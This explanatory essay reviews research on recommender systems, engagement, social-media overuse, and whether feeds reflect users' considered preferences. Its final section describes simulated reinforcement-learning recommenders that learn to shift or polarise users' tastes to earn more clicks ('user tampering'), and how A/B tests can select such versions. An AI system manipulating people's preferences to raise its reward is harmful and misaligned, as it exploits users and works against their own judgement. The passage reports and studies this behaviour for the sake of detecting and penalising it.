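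A platform's owner may also know more than the user about how good an item is. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a user who learns the quality of products slowly and a platform that knows which ones are "glossy", meaning that they look better than they are. The platform learns this from the experience of similar users, as their summary, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, explains. If the gloss wears off quickly, the user gains from the platform's knowledge. If it lasts, the platform can profitably keep offering her glossy products of low quality, and she loses. A larger choice of products makes the problem worse. Unlike the guest with the chips, who knows what chips are like, this user has a false belief about what she is getting.

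### What the chips model takes for granted

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's welfare never falls below zero because she correctly estimates what a visit is worth to her, which she can do without knowing p and q. Suppose instead that moreishness is 0.9 but she believes it is 0.5. She opens the app expecting a welfare of 4 and gets −4 from a session of fourteen clips. She will keep coming back until she corrects her estimate, so an owner can do more harm to users who misjudge themselves.

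The woman who watched for ninety minutes saw 45 clips at two minutes each. If she wanted five of them, 40 were unwanted, and her welfare for the evening would be −35 with the numbers used here. One such evening could be bad luck, but if it were typical, a user who knew that would delete the app. If she keeps opening it, she may be underestimating how long she will stay. Alternatively, each of the five clips she wanted may be worth at least nine times as much to her as the sleep it replaces, which would cover the loss, or the later clips may be worth something to her after all. A critic needs something like the first explanation to be true, and only evidence about real users can establish it.

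The possibility that later clips are worth something raises the question of whether the satisfaction of giving in to temptation should count towards a user's well-being when her preferences conflict. No data will settle this question, which *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (2024) identifies as the main drawback of models of this type. Kleinberg and colleagues count the satisfaction as nothing. If each unwanted clip gave her a pleasure worth 0.6, and that pleasure counted, the clip would lower her welfare by 0.4 instead of 1, and her welfare at a moreishness of 0.8 would be 3.4 instead of 1. If the pleasure were worth as much as the sleep, unwanted clips would not lower her welfare at all. Ignoring the pleasure seems more reasonable for someone like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who disowns the desire, than for someone who is glad to have it.

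The conflict between time spent and welfare depends mostly on three assumptions: that impulse can overrule judgement, that unwanted clips are worth less than the alternative, and that the owner sees only time. It depends much less on the model's unrealistic assumption that the user has the same chance of having had enough after every clip. In another version of the model, each clip is worth a little less than the one before, and the user plans when to stop. She plans to stop earlier when the content is more moreish, because she is wary of getting stuck. As moreishness increases, session length rises in stretches, with sudden drops in between, but time and welfare still conflict.

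### Temptation, and what else she could be doing

In the chips model, the outside option has a fixed value. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) lets that value vary. Its model scores every activity, including the outside option, for "enrichment", its real value to the user, and "temptation", its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two.

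One of the three once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight, when there was little else to do. Recommending something valuable doesn't help if the user then picks something else.

Suppose a user weights enrichment at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75. She can watch the one video the app recommends or do something else. On one evening the alternative is online gambling, which has an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 7, so it scores 5.25. On another it is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, so it scores 3.5.

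| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Score | If she could gamble | If she could revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 6 | 1 | 2.25 | Gambles, gets 0 | Revises, gets 8 |
| Science stunts | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Watches, gets 4 | Watches, gets 4 |
| Cat clips | 1 | 9 | 7 | Watches, gets 1 | Watches, gets 1 |

Both the gambler and the student ignore the lecture, which makes it the worst recommendation for the gambler and the best for the student. The gambler does best with something tempting enough to compete with gambling. Adding cat clips to either list would harm the user because she would choose them over everything else, whereas in a standard model an extra option can only help.

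Anwar and colleagues assume the owner knows all these quantities except which alternative is available at the moment. They prove that his optimal rule is to recommend, in each round, whatever maximises the enrichment he expects the user to end up with, on the app or off it. In tests on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items and 100 outside activities, the rule beat four other ways of ranking in every scenario they reported.

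Maximising engagement can be good for a user whose alternatives to the platform are bad enough. When the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by their ratings, because it kept them away from something worse. When the reverse was true, ranking by clicks drew users away from better uses of their time.

These results illustrate the model but don't test it. Anwar and colleagues built in a conflict between enrichment and temptation, and their typical user gave temptation about three times the weight of enrichment. They also ran a version with real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, but it didn't record what people had chosen from, so they simulated the options. To use the rule, an owner would have to know roughly how enriching people's alternatives are and assume that people give enrichment more weight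 when they rate something than when they choose it, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Owners who compete for attention

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) assumes that platforms seek profit, which the earlier models don't need to assume. Each platform earns revenue in proportion to the attention it gets and chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service gives the user less benefit for any given amount of time but makes additional time more valuable to her. For example, a game might make players fall behind whenever they stop playing. The user decides which platforms to join and then how to divide her time among them. On one interpretation, her long-run self makes the first decision and her short-run self makes the second.

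One formula for a user's benefit from a platform that fits these assumptions is 1 − e^−(a − d), where a is the number of hours she spends on it and d is how addictive it is. Suppose she has two hours a day for two platforms, neither of them addictive. She spends an hour on each, and her total benefit is about 1.26. If one owner raises d to 0.5, she spends an hour and a quarter on that platform and 45 minutes on the other, and her total benefit falls to about 1.06. If the other owner does the same, she goes back to spending an hour on each, and her total benefit falls to about 0.79. Neither owner has gained any of her time, but if only one made his platform non-addictive again, he would lose time to the other.

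A platform with no rivals would already have both of the user's hours, so it would have no reason to make itself addictive. Competition hurts her here because her time is scarce, and platforms can gain more of it only by taking it from each other. If she has time to spare, a monopolist can make its service quite addictive before she refuses to join, and competition would force it to offer her something better. Whether more competition would help therefore depends partly on how much spare time users have, which complicates the claim that a lack of rivals is to blame for addictive feeds.

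Ichihashi and Kim also find that if making a service more addictive costs money, platforms may make their services more addictive than is good even for themselves, and would all profit from reducing addictiveness together. That would give a company like Meta a commercial reason to accept limits on use only if its rivals do too. A cap on users' total time can also help them by reducing platforms' incentive to compete through addictiveness. Platforms that charge a fixed price and earn nothing from attention have no reason to be addictive, though under some conditions users are still better off with free services.

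The result follows from the assumption that owners can make a service worse overall while making each extra minute harder to give up. Ichihashi and Kim don't explain how an owner does this, but they show that habit formation could produce the effect. They say their model suits people who know they are susceptible and may stay away for that reason. It doesn't suit people who can join and then use the service in moderation.

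### Creators who make what the ranking rewards

So far the owner has chosen from a fixed set of clips, but on a real service people make clips in order to be recommended. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who can put effort into quality, which users like, or into "gaming tricks" such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users in the model refuse anything that would leave them worse off than not watching. One version uses the chips model directly, with span as quality and moreishness as the trick.

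Suppose a user's welfare from a video is 1 plus its quality minus its tricks, engagement is quality plus tricks, and tricks cost the creator nothing. The user will accept up to one unit of tricks in a video with a quality of 0, for an engagement of 1, and up to three units in a video with a quality of 2, for an engagement of 5. A creator who made the better video without tricks would get an engagement of only 2 and lose the recommendation. In the model, tricks therefore rise with quality, and the user's welfare from either video is 0.

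Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users and found that angrier tweets tended to have more likes. The correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the feed that Twitter ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological one. They treated anger as the trick and likes as a measure of quality. But likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may mean only that anger attracts likes.

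In one mathematical model, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending videos at random. When recommendations are random, creators gain nothing from adding tricks or improving quality, so they make the cheapest videos people will watch. When creators compete for engagement and tricks are free, they add tricks until users are barely willing to watch.

This assumes that even the video that costs least to make is worth watching, and that all users have the same tolerance for tricks. Without the first assumption, users get nothing under either system. Immorlica and colleagues construct some cases with two types of user in which engagement ranking does better than chance, and others in which it does worse.

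Differences among users can also hurt the platform's owner. If users vary enough in how much clickbait they will tolerate, each creator aims at a narrow group and has little reason to invest in quality. Total engagement can then be lower than if the owner had ranked content by quality alone, in which case even an owner who only wants to maximise time spent would do better to rank that way, if they could measure quality.

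## Whether people spend more time on platforms than they want

The chips model shows how a feed could keep people on it after they want to stop, but not how many people this happens to. In the spring of 2020, three economists asked 1,933 American smartphone users what they thought of their recent phone use. Some 42 per cent said it was about right, and nearly everyone else said it was too much. Those who thought it was too much would ideally have cut it by 34 per cent on average.

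Complaining about phone use is weak evidence of wanting to cut back, though, since people may complain only because they think they ought to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, therefore gave some people who complained a way to act on the complaint and recorded whether they used it.

### Limits that people set for themselves

The economists recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Everyone installed an Android app that logged which app was on the screen every five seconds. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

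A randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people could not raise it when they reached it. When the time was up, the app closed. Most people could then "snooze" the limit, some immediately and others after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes. A fifth could not snooze it.

The economists paid nobody to set a limit, yet 89 per cent of the group with the limit-setting feature set one tight enough to restrict their use, and 78 per cent still had such limits more than three weeks after the final survey. Over twelve weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16 per cent less) on the six apps than people without the feature. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

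Someone whose preferences never conflicted would have no reason to pay for this, because she could close the app. Paying makes sense for someone who, at noon, would rather not use the app at eleven that night but expects to want to by then. Economists call this a self-control problem. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement akrasia, or weakness of will.

A limit set in advance is better evidence of a user's considered preference than an engagement log or a complaint, because she sets it away from the pull of the feed and then has to give something up to keep it. If everyone had kept strictly to their limits, use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day. It fell by only 22, mainly because people snoozed their limits. The evidence is still imperfect because the totals combine snoozes that correct a plan that was too crude, such as to read a message from a sister, with snoozes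 to watch one more clip, which the limit was set to prevent.

The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched the use they had just called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. Only 5 per cent of their original sample already used an app to limit their phone use. This could mean that few people care much about the problem, or that the existing tools are too easy to override. About half of the time freed by the limits went to other apps on the same phone, so people's total screen time fell by only around ten minutes a day.

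### From 22 minutes a day to 31 per cent of use

The best-known figure from the experiment is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This figure depends on a second treatment, in which the economists paid a random quarter of participants to use the six apps less for three weeks, which worked out at $2.50 for each hour saved. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than everyone else for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit formation, meaning that using an app less now makes people want it less later.

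The calculation combines the two treatments:

1. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar reduces it by about 22 minutes.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day. A price of $1.09 an hour would have done the same. The economists take this as the size of the temptation, the extra value that an hour on the apps seems to have in the moment.
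3. An extra minute a day for three weeks adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on, or about half a minute in all. That half-minute strengthens the habit in turn. In the long run, each minute that temptation adds directly therefore becomes roughly two.
4. Removing temptation for good would thus reduce use by about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 per cent of 153.

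The third step is the weakest. If habit doubles the effect over time, the limits should have reduced use by more each week, but their effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people's motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. The 16 per cent is a measured difference between two groups, whereas the 31 per cent depends on the model being correct. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely when people could snooze them, and most of the alternative assumptions the economists tried gave higher figures.

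People also differ widely from the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for roughly a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Premise 3, that time spent differs from considered preferences, is therefore hardly true of the first group but very true of the second.

People predicted their own use fairly well. Those with neither treatment underestimated it by about six minutes a day, or 4 per cent, although the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. In the chips model, a user who correctly estimates what a visit is worth never ends up worse off than if she had stayed away. If the typical participant was like that, overuse reduced her gains from the apps but didn't eliminate them. The woman who planned ten minutes and watched for ninety would be an unusual case, though a daily average can include some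 evenings like hers.

The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, when 88 per cent of them said they were using their phones more than before. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that short video has grown dramatically since 2020. TikTok wasn't one of the six apps, and nobody in the study was under 18, so the 31 per cent is a poor guide to a teenager's TikTok use today.

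### Regret after a session

Regret shows what people think of a session afterwards, whereas limits show what they wanted beforehand. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which tries to predict regretted sessions from their context and wearable sensors, describes regret as the user's comparison of what she got with what she could have got. This is close to the chips model's comparison of a clip with the user's outside option.

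Earlier research cited in the study found that people rarely regret messaging and posting but often regret scrolling through feeds and recommendations. Most regretted sessions began with some purpose, which partly gave way to mindless viewing. This resembles the two phases of a session in the chips model.

But at breakfast, the woman who regrets her evening feels the lost sleep and no longer feels the pleasure of the clips, so her judgement differs from the one she made in bed and is not obviously fairer. People are also known to regret mostly things they did in the short term, while regrets about things they didn't do build up over the years. A survey the next morning will therefore pick up regret about a wasted hour but miss the later regret of someone who let a friendship lapse because she was never online.

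A third method is to interrupt people while they watch, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggested. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim and Kim (2026) tried something similar in a laboratory with 84 people watching short videos. Their app periodically showed viewers a live camera image of themselves, a selfie, their name or a black screen. They found that reminders of themselves helped people stop of their own accord. The black screen, included as a control, was the version people most wanted to use, and some said afterwards that they preferred their faint reflection in it to the camera image.

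This fits the idea that people sometimes keep watching only because nothing prompts them to decide whether to continue. It isn't conclusive, because people may find a live picture of their own slack face unpleasant enough to end a session they were enjoying.

### What people ask to be paid

People do not give these services up cheaply, although one might expect them to if they overuse them so much. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, in which TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform for four weeks and Instagram users wanted $47. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers told them they would later pick a sum of money at random and offer it only to those whose answers suggested they would accept it.

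Allcott and colleagues report estimates that individual platforms give their American users between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in value beyond what the users pay. They put the annual loss from overuse at about $20 billion, or roughly $80 per user.

These sums are compatible with a good deal of overuse. The payment someone demands for quitting a platform covers everything she does on it, including messages from friends and the first ten minutes she spends on it in bed. Premise 3 concerns the marginal minutes, which seem to be worth little. In the 2020 experiment, people gave up 39 per cent of their use for $2.50 an hour. A woman could, without contradiction, demand $55 to give up her video app for a month and pay $4 to avoid her last hour on it each night.

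Bursztyn and colleagues then asked students what they would pay, or want to be paid, if the platform went dark for everyone taking part at their university. The answers from current users changed direction:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, while others carry on | want $55 | want $47 |
| While the researchers also ask other participants on campus to quit | want $39 | want $37 |
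| With every participant on campus switched off | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

In the last case, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users preferred to have the platform off. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay more to have them off than those who did. The full study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), concludes that the two platforms make students better off by the usual measure, but that the result turns negative once the measure includes the harm to non-users. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist.

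The researchers asked users who wanted a platform switched off why they stayed on it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent gave for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), which covers follow-up research, reports a comparison with parties that people don't want to attend but feel they must because others are going.

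When asked directly, 57 per cent of Instagram users but only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, although TikTok users had offered more to switch it off. Perhaps some people would like everyone on campus to leave TikTok for a month but would still be sorry if it had never existed. Only 5 per cent of respondents preferred a world without a maps app, which the researchers included as a comparison.

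So the fact that people use a platform doesn't show that they are glad it exists. But a trapped student may have no self-control problem. Because her friends are on Instagram, she may judge on reflection that she should be there too, and she would then have no reason to limit her use. Her complaint is about what everyone else does, so it doesn't support premise 4, that the recommender system works on users' impulses.

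### Small effects on mood

If people spend far more time on platforms than is good for them, leaving should make them feel better, and it does, slightly. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid a random 27 per cent of them $150 to leave the platform for six weeks and paid the rest $25 to leave for one. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the company had no power to block the results.

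Leaving Facebook improved people's scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move the median user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 after leaving Instagram, though the researchers hadn't planned to analyse that group separately.

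*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reported an earlier experiment in which four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Participants reported watching more television alone and seeing more of their friends and family, and they continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended. This later reduction may be better evidence of their considered preferences than the change in mood, because by then they knew what a month without Facebook was like. The habit effect could also explain the reduction here.

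The small average effects count against the claim that platforms make most users miserable, but they are weaker evidence against premise 3. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The 2025 experiment therefore mostly compares one app with another, and provides little evidence about what would happen if people spent less time on their phones. People who left also lost the time they valued on the platform, not just the time they didn't. Those willing to quit for $25 a week probably valued the platform less than most users do.

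People don't always want, on reflection, what improves their mood. For example, a man may want to follow the news from his home country even though it depresses him. In the 2020 screen-time experiment, the people the economists paid to cut down reported better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness or anxiety. Someone who wants to free her evenings for study would consider that a success.

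### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found addiction in this sense in many of their participants. Psychiatrists use a stricter standard. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lists gambling as a behavioural addiction but not social media use.

Some specialists think social media addiction should be recognised. A Scientific American article quotes one who says that "there is a condition of social media addiction". The article also compares feeds to slot machines, which keep players pulling the lever by rewarding them unpredictably.

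Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), a team led from Cambridge, tested the comparison with drugs more directly in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* They started from a theory that addiction makes people want a drug more and more while liking it no better, or even less. They measured wanting by how willing people were to work for time on an app, and liking by asking them. In the first experiment, 95 young adults were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix, but liked TikTok less. The gap between wanting and liking was therefore larger for TikTok, but it came from weaker liking rather than the stronger wanting the theory predicts.

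The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they didn't. Both groups could earn either ordinary TikTok or a grey, silent version. An addict would be expected to keep working for a reward after it had lost its appeal, but those who felt addicted were no worse than the others at adjusting. None of the study's three signs of addiction correlated with people's scores on the most widely used questionnaire for social media addiction. Gunschera and colleagues conclude that the distress people report is real, but that comparing it to drug addiction may mislead those who try to treat it.

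The evidence for "no difference" is modest in places. The data favoured equal wanting for TikTok and Netflix by only about three to one, and equal wanting in the two TikTok groups by even less. Netflix also recommends what to watch next, so equal wanting for the two doesn't rule out that TikTok's recommendations increase wanting. Oddly, participants as a whole liked the grey, silent version much less but worked just as hard for it. Either losing colour and sound didn't reduce anyone's wanting, or the measure partly captured a willingness to get on with the task.

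Premise 3 can be true even if "addiction" is the wrong word. It requires only that people spend time in ways they would not choose on reflection, whatever happens in their brains. One of the findings against the addiction label even fits the premise rather well. People in the first experiment put in as much effort for TikTok as for something they enjoyed more, so an owner who judged the two services by effort alone would think them equally good.

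### Overuse of a platform and overuse caused by its ranking

These experiments support premise 3 for a substantial share of users, and most strongly for those who set limits and kept them. They provide much less evidence about recommender systems, because switching off Facebook removes birthday reminders, event invitations and advertisements as well as the ranked feed.

In the screen-time experiment, people set their tightest limits on Facebook, which would have cut their use by 20 minutes a day. Web browsers came second at 10 minutes, followed by YouTube at 8 and Instagram at 6. Browsers don't rank a feed, although people can use them to reach services that do. Participants also wanted to spend less time on games and messaging. Some overuse seems to happen without a ranked feed, simply because a phone is within reach.

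The research on regret comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking, because it compares features within the same services and finds that people regret viewing recommendations more than messaging. But people tend to write messages when they have something to say, and they may turn to the feed when they are bored or tired and likely to regret whatever they do next. The feed could also cause regret through something other than its ranking. The woman in bed might have stayed for ninety minutes because each clip started automatically, and a random selection might have kept her there nearly as long.

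In a 2026 brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song propose a distinction that could help to settle this question. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would prefer, choosing in advance, not to have it, and engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time on the app. Both kinds of feature increase time spent. A researcher could apply the distinction to ranking by randomly assigning users to different rankings in an otherwise identical app and giving them all a tool to limit their time. If the ranking that kept people on the app longest also led them to set tighter limits, they probably didn't want to spend the extra time.

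## How a recommender can change what its users want

The argument so far has taken the woman's desires as given. But suppose that two years ago she had no interest in videos of strangers' family quarrels, and now she looks for them every night. The stronger form of premise 4 is that a recommender system creates or strengthens the impulses it then serves. Researchers call it a preference shift when what the system shows a user changes what she wants.

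A recommender's owner could profit from such a shift in users' tastes because some tastes are easier to serve than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* points out that there may be more material for one taste than for another, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. If videos of quarrels are plentiful and bookbinding videos are scarce, a user who comes to love quarrels is worth more to the owner than one who loves bookbinding.

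### Planning for one click or for many

A system that optimises the next click shows the user whatever she is most likely to click now, given her current tastes. Computer scientists call such a system myopic. A system can instead optimise engagement over a long horizon, usually by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of actions brings the most reward. Here the actions are recommendations and the rewards are clicks or minutes. A number called the discount factor sets how much later rewards count. At 0 only the next click matters, and close to 1 a click many steps later counts almost as much as the next one.

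Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40 per cent of the left-wing posts she sees and 10 per cent of the right-wing ones. Each right-wing post also annoys her, which raises her click rate on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. A myopic system, which chooses each post to maximise immediate clicks, shows her thirty left-wing posts and gets about 12 clicks. A system that showed her seven right-wing posts first would get hardly any clicks on those, but she would then click on 75 per cent of the 23 left-wing posts that followed, giving a total of about 18 clicks.

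Facebook has begun to build reinforcement learning into its systems, according to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that one of the original motives for making recommenders plan further ahead was to reduce clickbait. Planning further ahead removes the incentive to show clickbait, but it can also create an incentive to change what users want.

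### The path from recommendation to reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal influence diagram to analyse the problem. The diagram has a node for each decision, state and reward, and arrows from causes to effects. In the simplest version, a recommendation affects the system's record of the user's clicks, and the record determines the reward.

They argue that this leaves something out. Alice and Bob, two students, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is likelier to click on an article about federal politics next. The diagram therefore needs another node, for interests that the record doesn't capture. One arrow runs from this node to the user's next response. Another runs into it from earlier recommendations, because what people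 read can change what interests them. There are now two routes to a reward:

- recommendation → recorded response → reward
- recommendation → the user's later interests → later response → later reward

Designers intend a recommender to earn its reward by finding something the user already likes, but it can also earn more by changing what she likes.

Carroll and colleagues say, informally, that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. The second route is necessary for an incentive to influence the user, but it isn't sufficient, because changing the user's interests must also increase that reward. The system would gain nothing from changing them if all interests led to the same reward, or if recommendations barely affected them. A myopic system also gains nothing, because its training doesn't reward it for the user's later responses.

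A system can also have an incentive and never act on it. It may have too little data or training to find the strategy that the incentive favours, or it may settle on a decent strategy and never try a better one. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for whether a system is acting on the incentive. The test compares the system's actual policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the system is exploiting its influence, which they call user tampering. Researchers can run this test in a simulation by switching the influence off, but they can't switch it off in people. The test doesn't show whether a system that exploits its influence has anything like an intention.

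### How repeated tests can have the same effect

Making the ranking system myopic removes its incentive to change users' tastes, but the company's tests can still select versions that change them. Suppose the owner of the woman's app compares two versions, both trained only to predict the next click. Version B happens to show slightly more family quarrels. Over three months its users acquire a taste for them and spend 2 per cent longer on the app, so the owner launches version B, retrains it on the data it has produced and tests another pair. The test selected B because it changed people's tastes, although neither version was trained to do so and the owner may never learn why B won.

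Carroll and colleagues think that retraining and tuning might in this way push short-term systems towards long-term manipulative strategies. David Krueger and colleagues studied a similar process in 2020 and distinguished two ways a system can get an audience that is easier to please. It can change its existing users, or it can attract more users who are already easy to please. Attracting such users could also help a system win a test without changing anybody's tastes.

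The strength of the pressure to change users' tastes depends on how long the tests last and what they measure. A one-week test can reward only changes in taste that happen within a week. Some owners pick ranking weights by how many users are still there months later, so slower changes can also affect which weights they pick.

### What simulated systems did to simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on a problem much like the one with the thirty posts. It could choose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and the simulated users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. With left-wing users, the trained system used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked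 on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists in the model did not react this way, and the system showed them posts that matched their existing tastes.

A much cruder system earned similar rewards by showing random posts for the first third of the run and then showing only posts from the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because their algorithm kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though it added little reward. The result also suggests that an owner in this simulated world could have ruled out the strategy and lost little reward.

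*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* simulates tastes in general, representing each preference and each item as a direction. Users value an item most when its direction matches their preference. They choose items partly at random but favour those they like. Their preferences also drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, because it is convenient to like what one is going to get. The researchers started all the users near one direction and made choices more predictable for users near two others, so that users who moved there would engage more.

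The long-horizon system drove users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic system did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers scored what users watched by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed on a feed of random items.

| System | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
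|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system scored highest on engagement (first column), which is all that an ordinary system measures. But what its users watched had no value by the standards they started with.

The penalty adds the other two columns to the system's objective, so the system gains little from changing a user's preferences if only her changed self would enjoy the result. The penalised system predictably scores well on the measures it was trained to maximise, but the drop in engagement is informative. The paper describes the result as "slightly lower engagement", but few owners would consider a 30 per cent drop, from 7.49 to 5.28, slight.

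The owner of a real recommender wouldn't know the rules by which users' tastes change. The researchers therefore trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it in place of the true rules. A penalised system trained this way did nearly as well as one trained with the true rules. But the researchers had to assume how preferences lead to choices. A moderately wrong assumption did little damage in their tests, though real behaviour may be harder to interpret. For example, if someone stops on a video because another person is talking to them, the model would wrongly count the pause as interest.

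The researchers built a profitable way of changing people into both simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans based theirs on evidence that seeing opposing views can polarise people, and they call it greatly simplified. The 2022 paper acknowledges that its set-up was chosen so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. So the simulations support the claim that, if there is a profitable way to change users, a learning system can find it.

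*SimUSER* (2025) simulates 50 users with a language model instead of hand-written rules. When the recommender system offered only action and horror films, these users came to rate both genres more highly, especially after more than twenty pages of recommendations. Psychologists would expect this from repeated exposure, but the language model may have been imitating descriptions of people in its training data.

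### Which changes count as unwanted

Any penalty on preference shifts needs a baseline, because tastes change anyway and some of the changes a system causes are welcome. The simplest baseline is what the user wanted at the start. That baseline would penalise a news service whose readers had become better informed. Carroll and colleagues also mention software that orders maths exercises to help students learn, which would be useless if it didn't change them.

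Comparing a recommender with a random feed is meant to account for changes in taste that would happen anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* says the ideal comparison would be with how a person's tastes would develop if she could survey everything available and had full control over the process. Nobody can observe such a person, so the paper uses random recommendations, which no one is steering. But random recommendations aren't neutral, because in the simulation they also moved users' tastes, towards the opposite region from the one the long-horizon system favoured.

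Other possible baselines are a chronological feed, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and the choice could change the conclusion about the same user. If people left to themselves would have grown more polarised, a system that calmed them down would count as interfering. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues propose that designers specify which parts of a person, such as moods or beliefs, the system should have no incentive to change, but someone still has to decide which parts to include.

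It is also hard to tell whether someone's tastes have changed or they have discovered a taste they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn what they like from what they consume, so their choices can change while their underlying tastes stay the same. What they learn depends on which things they encounter together. If every bookbinding video the woman sees has a charming presenter, she can't tell whether she likes bookbinding or the presenter. In the model, people learn most when they try one thing at a time, but a provider may profit from making it harder for them to learn.

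An owner could avoid some of these difficulties by asking users beforehand which changes they want, and afterwards whether they approve of what happened. Later approval alone is weak evidence, since Frankfurt's willing addict also approves of his addiction. The case is easy to judge when the woman's earlier and present views agree. But if she would have been dismayed two years ago to learn that she would spend her nights on family quarrels, and is now quite happy with it, asking her doesn't settle which view should count.

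### What happens to real users' tastes

Feeds change quickly. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes test accounts whose interests the researchers had chosen. In one set of tests, the share of videos matching those interests grew rapidly after the first day, to between 60 and 80 per cent. The tests show how fast TikTok's system adapts to a user, but they can't show whether a person watching those videos would have come to want more of them.

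People's behaviour can also change for a long time without any change in their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign to promote social good made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this mainly to the recommender system, which had learned from what people did during the campaign and rearranged their feeds accordingly. Someone who saw only the viewing records might have concluded that the campaign had changed what people wanted.

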